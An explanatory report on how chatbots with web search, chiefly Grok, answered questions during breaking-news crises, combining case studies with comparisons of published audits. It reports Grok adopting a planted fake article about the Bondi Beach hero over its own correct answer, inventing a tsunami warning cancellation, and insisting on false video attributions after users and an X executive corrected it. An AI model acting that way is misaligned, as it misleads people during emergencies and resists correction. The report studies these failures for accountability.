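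Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Including replies that accepted the damage but named another airport raises the figure to 34%. X doesn't record when a note becomes visible, but the earliest screenshot of this one is from 2:39 p.m. US Eastern time. Grok cited the note a minute later and went on to use it in 67 replies as evidence that the video was fake. In a few cases it still said the footage looked real.

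DFRLab reports that accuracy improved after the note but doesn't give the later error rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The number of wrong replies before the note was fairly small, at most about 76. Since 67 of the 312 replies cited the note, no more than 245 came before it, and 31% of those were wrong. Many more people may have read them.

The timing and the citations leave little doubt that the note led Grok to the correct answer. The note stated it in text, so Grok no longer had to infer it from the picture. But it came too late for anyone who had asked earlier, and notes usually take many hours to become visible.

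Grok also accepted an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv as real, this time citing accurate reports on the war from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets would have reported Iranian strikes whether the video was real or fake, so their reports were no evidence either way. A rule telling Grok to trust established newsrooms would not have prevented this mistake, because Grok needed a source about the video itself.

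Grok also told one user that Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military and told another that it wasn't. The profile carried the label "Commentary account", but it also had a blue checkmark, which DFRLab thinks may have added to the confusion.

Grok did better with a rumor about Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general. A post on June 13 claimed that Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. It got more than four million views on X, and many users asked Grok about it. DFRLab examined over 170 of the replies and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. This was probably an easier test, because there was no picture to misread and no reports of a similar event that could seem to confirm the rumor. Grok could still have been more helpful by telling users that the same author had posted the claim before as an April Fool's joke.

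### A tsunami warning that was still in force

A month later, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula sent a tsunami across the Pacific. Official records make this case unusually easy to check. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) records the first watch for Hawaii. A timeline by the center's director, McCreery, in *PTWC Response as a US TWC* puts the warning at 00:43 UTC on July 30, the afternoon of July 29 in Hawaii. The Hawaii Tourism Authority's *Tsunami Update #2* (2025) gives the time of the downgrade.

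| Hawaii time, July 29, 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:25 p.m. | The earthquake occurs |
| 1:33 p.m. | The center issues a tsunami watch for Hawaii |
| 2:43 p.m. | The center issues a tsunami warning |
| 3:23 p.m. | The center cancels the warning, according to Grok |
| Evening | Waves reach Hawaii |
| 10:38 p.m. | The center downgrades the warning to an advisory |

Grok told users that evening that the center had canceled the warning because data showed no significant waves, and that Hawaii was safe. The warning stayed in force for more than seven hours after the cancellation Grok reported, and the advisory that replaced it still meant dangerous currents near the shore. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), a reprint of an SFGATE report, says Grok repeated the error to several users and cited sources incorrectly. Hawaii escaped major damage, and there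 is no report that anyone stayed in a danger zone because of Grok.

Four minutes after the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings covered Hawaii and parts of Alaska, so it had access to the right information. The basis for its false answer is unknown. The 3:23 p.m. time may have come from a real notice about another place or an earlier event, or Grok may have invented it. Grok can't have mistaken a same-day time on the US mainland for Hawaiian time, because the earthquake hadn't happened yet at 3:23 p.m. in New York, California or Alaska.

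Users reported similar errors in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above its search results. This evidence is weaker because The Star doesn't reproduce the summaries, and one of the critics had made the summary appear by adding "+ai" to the search. Google replied that Search updates automatically as new information appears online, and that it now displayed a dedicated alert about the tsunami.

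The previous month, AI Overviews had made a clearer mistake about the fatal Air India crash. According to BGR's *Google AI Overviews Strike Again Following The Fatal Air India Crash*, it told some people searching for news of the crash that the plane, a Boeing 787, was an Airbus, and some summaries specified an A330-243. The cause of the error is also unknown, but both cases involved a question about a simple fact in text, so misread images are unlikely to explain them.

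### The hero of Bondi Beach

On December 14, 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people. Ahmed Al Ahmed, a 43-year-old tobacconist, wrestled a weapon from one of them. By early Monday morning, Grok was crediting a nonexistent 43-year-old IT professional named "Edward Crabtree" instead.

According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, this began when two users who objected to a viral post praising Ahmed's bravery as representative of Islam started questioning Grok. One asked for the hero's real name, and Grok correctly answered Ahmed. The other then gave Grok the text of an article about Crabtree, and Grok repeated it, including an invented visit from the prime minister.

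The article came from The Daily, a site registered on the day of the attack. Information Age could open only one other article there, a fake story about a climate summit, and most links led nowhere. The false story about the attack also kept the real hero's age, which may have made it easier to confuse with genuine reports.

A model has to retrieve a planted post before it can follow it, but it already has an article pasted into the conversation, so the attack depends only on whether the model follows the article. Grok had just given the right answer and abandoned it for an anonymous text. This is the clearest case of choosing the wrong source, since Grok didn't need to search for the false article and a correct account was available.

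It is less clear how Crabtree got into other conversations. Grok contradicted a post celebrating Ahmed, telling a confused user that the hero was Crabtree, and it mentioned him to someone asking about a children's book. It may have found the article, posts that repeated it, or its own earlier replies. Several other accounts were also trying to feed it false information, with mixed success. When Information Age asked where the name came from, Grok pointed to The Daily. A chatbot's account of its own errors is weak evidence, but here reporters could open the page and check when the site was registered.

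Grok's answers gradually improved as users corrected it, though it still occasionally named Crabtree. It also misidentified Ahmed as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, and nobody has traced the source of that error. xAI replied to the magazine's questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

### One school, three countries

On the morning of February 28, 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in wars, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. A video of a crowd outside a smoking, partly collapsed building soon spread on X, and a user asked Grok exactly when and where it was filmed.

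Chandra (2026), in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, collected three incompatible answers from Grok about where the video came from. Grok first said it showed the aftermath of the 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. Asked for proof, it linked to an NBC News report whose footage looked nothing like the video. When a user pointed this out, Grok insisted that the crowds, the smoke and a silver car all matched, and denied that any strike had hit an Iranian school. It told other users that the video came from a 2021 attack on a school in Kabul, Afghanistan. Later, it told some that the video was new and came from Minab.

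Chandra dates all three answers to March 1, but the embedded posts with the Peshawar and Minab answers are dated February 28. Time zones probably explain the difference. BOOM, which published the article, is in India, where March 1 began at 18:30 UTC on February 28. If the embedded dates are in UTC, these two answers came between 10 p.m. and 3:30 a.m. Minab time, so Grok changed its answer from Pakistan to Iran in under six hours. By then at least ten hours had passed since the strike.

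A correct location was also posted on X on February 28. In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), the journalist who posted it, Nilo Tabrizy, explains how she found it. She ran screenshots of the video through several reverse image search engines and found no copy from before that day. A source had told her which road the school was on, so she searched along it on satellite images for about half an hour, matching the trees and the outline of the building. Then she saw on Telegram that someone else had already matched the video to the site, which helped her confirm the exact spot. Two other investigators independently reached the same coordinates, which Airwars still lists.

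The reverse image search alone would have been good evidence against both of the old dates Grok gave. However, the posts' dates don't show whether Tabrizy's coordinates were public before Grok's first wrong answer, so Grok may not have been able to find them.

### Did false posts lead Grok astray?

Grok clearly misread the Minab video, since it claimed an exact match with footage that looked completely different. Two European broadcasters found signs that false posts also contributed. According to RTÉ, the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat said misinformation on X had shaped Grok's answer about Kabul. Some users were claiming at the time that the strike had never happened and that the footage was propaganda. EBU Spotlight reports that the fact-checking team of RTVE, Spain's public broadcaster, saw Grok stick to its mistake for hours and call media reports a hoax, while accepting unsupported messages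 from disinformation accounts.

RTVE's observation is the stronger of the two because it concerns what Grok did in conversation. It suggests that unsupported claims helped the error persist, but it doesn't show where the error came from. The main evidence for 3Cat's explanation is that Grok and some users were making the same claim at the same time. DW found a viral post that also assigned the Minab video to Peshawar. Grok may have retrieved that post, or the user may have copied Grok, depending on which came first. Settling this would require the times of the earliest posts and a log of Grok's search results, and nobody has published the log.

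The model's training may also explain the error. Its training data may have included nothing on the Minab school but would have included a lot about Peshawar and Kabul, which were among the most widely reported school attacks of recent years. Given a damaged school and a grieving crowd, it may have named the closest match in that data. Grok also mistook new photographs from Gaza for pictures of older events. In July 2025, it identified a new picture of a girl begging for food there as one of a Yazidi girl near Iraq's Sinjar mountain in August 2014, DW reports. A few days later, it placed AFP's photograph of a malnourished nine-year-old in Gaza City in Yemen in 2018.

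This could explain the first wrong answer, which false posts may then have reinforced. If this guess is right, filtering bad accounts out of the search results would do little to fix the error, because it began in the model's memory.

### How the errors reached other people

People soon used Grok's answers about Minab against journalists. Ara (2026), a Catalan newspaper, describes the anger at EFE, Spain's main news agency, after Grok misidentified a video EFE had just published as an old clip from Kabul. The agency's professional committee complained, and users responded with abuse. According to Ara, Grok's correction did not go viral, while the false answer kept circulating. In Germany, the fact-checking newsroom Correctiv (2026) rebutted a claim on March 5, five days after the strike, that the broadcaster ZDF had used the 2014 Peshawar footage in its report on Minab.

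Chatbots also misidentified pictures of the funerals. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that later checks confirmed it was authentic. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* found that Grok told some users that images of the graves came from Jakarta and gave others a different explanation. Gemini said the photograph was taken in Turkey after the 2023 earthquake.

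Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people get from dismissing real evidence as fake. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation does damage even if it is later disproved, because the doubt has already spread by then. A chatbot that calls real footage old or fake within minutes gives people who want to deny an event something to quote. After Grok's mistake about the girl in Gaza City, users publicly accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation for sharing a genuine news photograph.

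### How a question can change the answer

ASL19, an organization that works on information access in Iran, also found that Grok's answer could depend on the language of the question. When asked about an AI-generated video of many missiles falling and hitting without a sound, Grok gave a different wrong answer in each of two languages. In English, it said the video was real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. In Arabic, it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza.

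Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok partly guesses what an image shows from the words of the question. Another of ASL19's examples fits this explanation. An AI-generated picture of a missile carried the words "In memory of Epstein Island victims", but Grok transcribed them as "Death to Israel", a more predictable phrase for an Iranian missile. Such guessing may also explain why Grok invented captions in the airport video that named places already in the news.

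Mahadevan recommends asking a chatbot to describe what it can see in a picture, read any visible text and list what is unclear. Most people under a viral post instead ask a question such as "Is this real?", which pushes the model to guess beyond what the picture shows.

ASL19 presents a selection of striking failures and doesn't say how many answers it reviewed. The two replies it presents about the missile video could also differ for reasons other than language, since the airport case shows that Grok can contradict itself within a minute. Someone would have to ask the same question many times in each language to separate the effect of language from this inconsistency.

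### When users corrected Grok and it didn't listen

On March 5, 2026, Elon Musk encouraged users to have Grok "fact check and ask questions about any post". RTÉ collected several cases from that period in which the answer was still wrong after people pointed out the mistake.

One concerned a real video of fire that had spread along a Tehran boulevard's drainage canals after Israeli strikes. Grok identified it as the Skirball Fire, a 2017 wildfire beside a Los Angeles freeway. Users wrote Community Notes on Grok's reply and posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told Grok to revise its answer to match the note. Grok replied that it had checked again and that the clip still matched the California fire.

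Grok dismissed the evidence by claiming that the Persian signs in the video were edited and that there were no verified reports of burning oil in the drains in the exact scene shown. The second argument is weak in the first hours of a crisis, when most scenes have no verified report yet. Grok had news reports that strikes on Tehran's oil depots had caused large fires, but treated them as irrelevant to the video. With the collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv, it had made the opposite mistake and accepted news of a real attack as proof.

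In the airport case, Grok had started citing a Community Note within about a minute. Here it rejected one even when an executive of the platform directed it to the note. This may be because the airport note was attached to the post people were asking about, while this one contradicted something Grok had already said in the thread. A model that takes its earlier answers as input may tend to stay consistent with them. Grok had also changed in the nine months between the two cases, which could explain some of the difference.

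The other case began on Sunday, March 8, when a large fire broke out at Glasgow's Central Station. A Turkish-language account with a blue checkmark posted a video of it on X and claimed it showed firefighters in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. The post already had a note, visible to some users, saying the video wasn't from Tel Aviv. But Grok told a user that the scene was consistent with reports of missile debris. It later changed its answer, saying the video showed a residential fire in Tel Aviv from 2024.

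Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked all three chatbots about the video, and ChatGPT and Gemini made nearly the same mistake. ChatGPT said it matched footage of an apartment fire in Tel Aviv, named the street, and said an Israeli news outlet had posted the footage on October 26, 2024. One of the Gemini models also dated the video to October 2024.

ChatGPT and Gemini probably drew on a common source, perhaps a post or news report about an actual fire, because they are unlikely to have invented the same month independently. Grok's public reply could have been among the texts they found, though it named only the year. None of this is confirmed, but anyone who asked a second chatbot to check the first could easily have mistaken their agreement for corroboration.

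### Evidence from other assistants

Full Fact's trial provides the widest set of examples from assistants other than Grok. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models shortly before publishing their article and again afterwards. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after. It doesn't give the total number of questions, and one listed error can cover several chatbots, so the figure can't be turned into an error rate.

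About 27 of the 33 early errors involved a picture or video. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israeli missile defenses, and a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier. Two Gemini models and Grok misidentified a gas explosion in Russia as a fire in Belfast. Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabeled as AI-generated real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates.

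Several errors involved fake pictures of real events, as with the collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv. After arsonists attacked a Jewish charity's ambulances in London in March, Grok accepted an AI-generated image of the ambulances on fire as real. After a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window on a Ryanair flight, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of the window. Fake images of real events can be hard to detect because a search for the event brings up real news.

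Publishing a fact-check often helped. All the chatbots that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right afterwards, and Grok and a Gemini model cited Full Fact when they corrected other answers. But Grok still accepted a fake image of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-generated. Grok also withdrew an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed he wasn't the mayor.

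The companies objected to Full Fact's method, which used the connections meant for software developers rather than the apps most people use. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, although Full Fact described Gemini 3.1 Pro as part of Google's newest generation. Google also said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. But it ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were probably already online for Gemini to find, so the result is weak evidence of what a user would have seen in the first hours.

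OpenAI pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. If a chatbot couldn't open a link or view the media behind it, it may have guessed from the caption and the question. Its answer would then look like a misreading of an image it had never viewed. Better image analysis would not fix that, but the chatbot could at least tell the user that it couldn't view the file.

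Chatbots also make mistakes when users supply the picture. When NPR gave ChatGPT and Gemini an image during the June 2025 war, both correctly said it wasn't from that conflict but attributed it to the wrong military operation, according to Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025). Anthropic's Claude said it couldn't authenticate the material NPR sent. The same month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a photograph of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Some users submitted it to ChatGPT, which said it was fake, and accusations against Newsom spread online. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his team then established that the photograph was real.

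## How accurate are chatbots with live search on breaking news?

Audits of chatbots seem to contradict one another, but they used different kinds of questions and scoring methods. In one test from February 2026, the best chatbots correctly answered about 95% of questions about the day's news. In another, from August 2025, ten chatbots repeated a false claim more than a third of the time. None of the audits followed a crisis through its first hours.

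### Questions about the day's news

The 95% figure comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Every day from February 9 to 22, 2026, the researchers collected the top stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote 25 questions a day from each service's stories, each with five possible answers. Six chatbots with web search then answered all 2,100 questions, typically within a day of the story's publication.

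Most questions were about a small detail, such as which city had hosted the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and Grok 4 got 95.0%, but that gap means little because Gemini 3 Flash had written the questions. GPT-5 got 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini got 69.0%.

Multiple choice makes the task easier, because a chatbot can rule out unlikely options. Suzgun and colleagues measured the effect by running one day's questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 71% without them. Grok 4 lost 13 points and GPT-4o mini lost 22, though the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. Someone who asks about a video on X doesn't supply five possible answers, so the lower figure is the better guide to everyday use.

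Turning search off lowered accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. Random guessing would get 20% right, so the models could still answer some questions from what they had learned in training or could infer.

Suzgun and colleagues also had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it found a related source with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. In one example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English-language industry page that gave the share as 10% to 12%, and answered 10%.

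In most of these errors, the chatbot failed to find the right source rather than finding a false one. The page about sailors wasn't a rumor, and a filter for unreliable sites would probably have let it through. The split between causes is approximate. All three models chose the same category for only 54.5% of the errors, and what looks like a search failure can be the chatbot's own mistake if it wrote a poor query. The test had no pictures or videos, so it provides no evidence about whether chatbots misread footage.

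Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3% accuracy, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. Without GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% elsewhere, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). The chatbots wrote and reasoned well in Hindi but cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. BBC Hindi also ran more local stories, which were harder in every language. All the questions came from servers in the United States, which may have favored English pages. A flood in a Hindi-speaking district would combine these problems, since the earliest reports would probably be local and in Hindi.

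The main limitation for breaking news is that each answer was already in a BBC report. The BBC is prominent, and other outlets had often published the same facts, so chatbots could answer correctly without citing it. The test therefore measures how well chatbots find news that journalists have already reported, and can't show how they answer in the first ten minutes after an event such as an explosion.

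### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember a detail or believe a false caption, then repeat the error in their questions. Suzgun and colleagues tested how chatbots handle such errors with 100 altered English questions for each of four models. In one question, the chatbots were told that rescuers had found the bodies of all nine people missing in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, then were asked who the six survivors were. One answer option described the nine victims, and the chatbots could also choose a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

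| Model | Right on ordinary questions, full test | Right on altered questions | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did barely better than random guessing, which would get about 17% right. Claude detected most of the mistakes in the questions but often chose a wrong option anyway. In an ordinary conversation, such an answer might still help by alerting the user to a problem with the question. Grok more often reached the right answer without pointing out the mistake, so its users would be less likely to discover that they had been misinformed.

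Some of the errors were fairly mild. One question asked for the Heritage Foundation's estimate of how much of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had started or completed. The real figure was 53%, but it came from a different organization, so a chatbot that answered 53% was marked wrong even though only the source was incorrect. Suzgun and colleagues designed the questions to mislead, and they describe the results as suggestive of the limits of these systems, not as an error rate for everyday use.

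Questions with false premises are common in a crisis. A user who sees old footage labeled as a new attack may ask when the missile hit rather than whether one did.

### The trade between refusals and errors

NewsGuard tests chatbots only on claims it has already found to be false. TechBriefly (2025) reports that NewsGuard chose ten claims for its August 2025 audit and again used neutral, leading and malicious prompts. Ten chatbots answering one prompt of each kind per claim would give 300 answers.

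Over one year, chatbots' refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the rate at which they repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a structural tradeoff and says chatbots that once declined to answer now search the web and treat unreliable sites and posts as credible.

The increase in false answers can't be explained entirely by chatbots answering more prompts. In 2024, they answered 69% of prompts and gave false answers to 18% of all prompts, so 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered every prompt in 2025 with the same error rate, 26% of the answers would have been false, not 35%. Either the prompts they used to decline were harder, the claims in 2025 were harder, or search made some of the other answers worse. The audit can't show which. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that during the year companies gave chatbots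 web access and updated them to respond to more prompts. Both changes made chatbots more accurate on some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation.

After the change, chatbots gave about 14 more answers per 100 prompts that didn't repeat the falsehood and 17 more that did. If a refusal neither helps nor harms, the change was worthwhile only if a good answer helps at least 1.2 times as much as a false one hurts. That seems unlikely for a question about whether an evacuation order is still in force. But the prompts included some written to produce misinformation, so the change was probably better for ordinary users than these figures suggest.

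The chatbots' results also varied widely around the average. According to The Decoder, Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini 16.67%. With 30 prompts each, that is three answers against five, too small a difference to show that Claude was better. Perplexity's change is much harder to attribute to chance, since it debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later.

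The January edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that 11 chatbots, tested on ten claims, repeated falsehoods more than 28% of the time. This may be a real improvement on the earlier 35%, but the audits use claims that are spreading at the time, and with only ten claims, one or two easier ones could account for much of the difference. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots in May, but its public summary gives no overall rate, so it isn't clear whether the improvement continued.

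Refusals are still rare on X. Wack and Warren found that Grok declined to give a verdict on 2.1% of the posts it answered questions about in January and February 2026. It gave a mixed verdict on another 20.0% and called the rest true or false.

NewsGuard tests chatbots only on false claims, so one that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. Of the posts on X that Grok called either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. If those verdicts are roughly right, people on X doubt true posts about as often as false ones, and a chatbot that rejected everything would be wrong about half the time. An audit that uses only false claims can't detect when a chatbot rejects something true, as Grok did when it insisted that the video of the bombed school in Minab was old footage.

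### How chatbots compare with search engines

A chatbot that makes mistakes may still be better than a search engine. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them. For each narrative, they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the narrative was true. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

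NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it began with an accurate reply, analyzed the claim or its sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. It rated an answer that did none of these a complete failure, and anything in between muddled. On average, chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries usually debunked the falsehood, while those on Microsoft's Bing usually didn't.

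The comparison favors search engines because a page passes if it has a single good link, even if the reader never opens it. It also favors chatbots because muddled answers don't count as failures. For example, Meta AI told testers that a French magazine had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally, but the magazine had published no such report. The answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation, so someone who read only the beginning would have been misled.

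Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The second objection is reasonable for ordinary searches but weaker in a crisis, when many people may ask about the same false story. The test's timing is a bigger problem for judging accuracy in the first hours of a crisis. The narratives had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, NewsGuard had already fact-checked each one, and the chatbots often had months of coverage to search.

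### How chatbots compare with fact-checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied replies that people had received on X. For a sample of 100 posts, they compared ratings by the Grok and Perplexity accounts with ratings by professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

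If professional fact-checkers agree with one another on only 64% of ratings, even a chatbot that was always right would sometimes disagree with them. Grok's 54.5% agreement rate therefore doesn't mean it was wrong about the other 45.5%. It is fairer to compare the chatbots with the human rate, and both did significantly worse than another fact-checker would have.

Wack and Warren cite a later version of the study, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time across 188 posts, while three fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap was 1.4 points, down from 9.5 in the earlier version, and more than half of that change came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers. On doubtful posts, Grok may agree with fact-checkers nearly as often as they agree with one another, but their disagreement makes them a fairly uncertain standard.

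Asking both Grok and Perplexity is only a weak check. Renault and colleagues found that the two gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they had both rated, and opposite ratings, one true and one false, to 13.6%. Wack and Warren found more agreement when they used a Perplexity model to check Grok's definite verdicts. Among the posts the model could judge, its verdict matched Grok's for 84.2% of those Grok had rated true and 79.8% of those Grok had rated false. Most of the disagreement in the first comparison may therefore involve posts that at least one chatbot rated partly true or unclear.

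These replies can change what people believe. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading a chatbot's fact-check improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew the answer came from Grok, their reactions differed by political party, which didn't happen with Perplexity. People presumably often trust a chatbot's mistaken fact-checks too.

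There is also evidence that AI can write corrections people find useful. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a system that searched the web and X and wrote Community Notes. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters with neutral political leanings scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

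X showed only 13% of the AI notes to everyone, compared with 18% of the human ones, at least partly because the system could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it. When a post had both kinds of notes, the human one came first 66% of the time. The raters judged whether notes were helpful, not whether independent experts would call them accurate, so a clear, neutral note with good links could earn a high rating and still contain a mistake.

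### Full Fact's errors by chatbot

Full Fact's trial came closer to breaking news than the other audits because its reporters first questioned the chatbots before publishing their own fact-check. The 39 major errors it found can't be turned into an error rate, but the list of the 33 made before publication allows a rough comparison between models, since Full Fact routinely asked every model about the claims it was checking.

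| Model | Listed errors it took part in |
|---|---|
| Grok | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

This is better evidence of a weakness in Grok than the number of its mistakes that people have noticed on X, where its answers are easier to find. But Full Fact lists only errors, so another model that often declined to identify pictures would have a shorter list even if it were no better at recognizing them.

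Grok came second of six on the BBC questions, yet it made more than twice as many of the errors on Full Fact's list as any other model. This is most likely because the BBC questions were all text, while most of Full Fact's errors involved a picture or video. A model that is very good at finding published facts can still be poor at recognizing where a video was filmed.

OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact testing chatbots through developer APIs. The same objection applies to the study by Suzgun and colleagues, where it would cast doubt on high scores as well as low ones. Testing this way may overstate Grok's accuracy. Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok available to developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public account did, and not significantly less often than fact-checkers agreed with one another.

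### Why the results differ so much

Most of the disagreement between the audits disappears once their questions are placed side by side.

| Audit | What the chatbots had to judge | What they could already find online | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | Details of real events | A BBC report | Best models above 90% with options |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims, some with hostile prompts | Evidence that the claim was false | 35% repeated |
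| NPR | False state-backed stories | Often months of coverage | About three-quarters debunked |
| Full Fact | Viral claims, mostly with pictures | Usually not Full Fact's own article | 39 major errors, no rate |
| Renault and colleagues | Posts that users had questioned | Varied by post | 54.5% to 57.7% agreement with fact-checkers |

Invented events are more likely than real ones to fall into a data void, which helps explain why chatbots appeared more accurate in Russian in one audit than in another. On facts from BBC Russian, they did nearly as well as in English. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested chatbots on NewsGuard's false claims in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. Counting refusals as failures raised these rates, but a search in Russian for a Kremlin claim is also likely to return many sites that support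 it.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from scoring. NewsGuard's failure rate of just over 28% in January 2026 is close to the roughly one-quarter of narratives that chatbots failed to debunk in NPR's test six months later. NewsGuard's result sounds more alarming mainly because it emphasized the failures, while NPR emphasized the successes. NPR also counted muddled answers as failures but left out the malicious prompts that NewsGuard uses.

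The search system matters as much as the model. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 questions about events from November and December 2025. Most questions required combining information from several articles. The models all used the same search tool, with a limit of five searches and five page visits. The best model answered 84.5% of the questions correctly and the worst 11.0%. When two models were tested with their own companies' search systems instead, GPT-5.2 improved from 74% to 90% with OpenAI's, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 40% with Anthropic's.

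Zhang, McKeown and Muresan could only speculate about the reasons, since the companies reveal little about how their systems work. But the result makes it risky to call a model accurate or inaccurate without naming its search tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90.4% of the BBC questions right with web search, more than twice its score in their study. The BBC questions were simpler and multiple-choice, which probably explains much of that difference.

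An audit can also give chatbots evidence that nobody had when the claim first spread. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) measured the effect of this by working out when each piece of evidence had appeared online for claims in AVeriTeC, a standard collection that fact-checkers have investigated. A small model got 78.2% of the claims right using only evidence that predated them, and 84.4% using all of it. They attribute about half of the gain to hindsight. The rest probably came from having more material, since the stricter test left out the many pages with no usable date.

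Lu and Setiawan found almost no difference in a second collection, but only about 4% of its evidence was newer than the claims. The advantage could be much larger than six points in a crisis, because reliable evidence is scarce in the first hour and much more of it appears by the next day.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these audits shows whether live social posts make answers more or less accurate. Suzgun and colleagues switched off all search, so their result combines the effect of news pages with that of any posts the chatbots found. Li and Bakker's system always searched the web and X together. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It did not test breaking news and acknowledges that performance there may be worse.

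Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test over time in *LiveFact*. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and used a language model to write 4,392 claims about them. They gave 18 models only the evidence available three days before each event made headlines, on the day, or three days later. Human reviewers changed the correct answer to "ambiguous" whenever there wasn't yet enough evidence to decide.

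| Evidence available up to | Claims nobody could yet settle | GPT-5.2's accuracy | Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 3,698 | 80.7% | 23.7% |
| The day itself | 1,598 | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Three days after | 1,489 | 77.3% | 69.4% |

Llama 3.3, an older model from Meta, usually gave a definite answer when there was no basis for one. GPT-5.2 was far better at identifying when a claim couldn't be judged. But a program that called every claim ambiguous would have scored 84.2% on the earliest evidence, higher than any of the 18 models. GPT-5.2 did better than that program on a measure that gives equal weight to true, false and ambiguous claims, so it wasn't simply calling every claim ambiguous.

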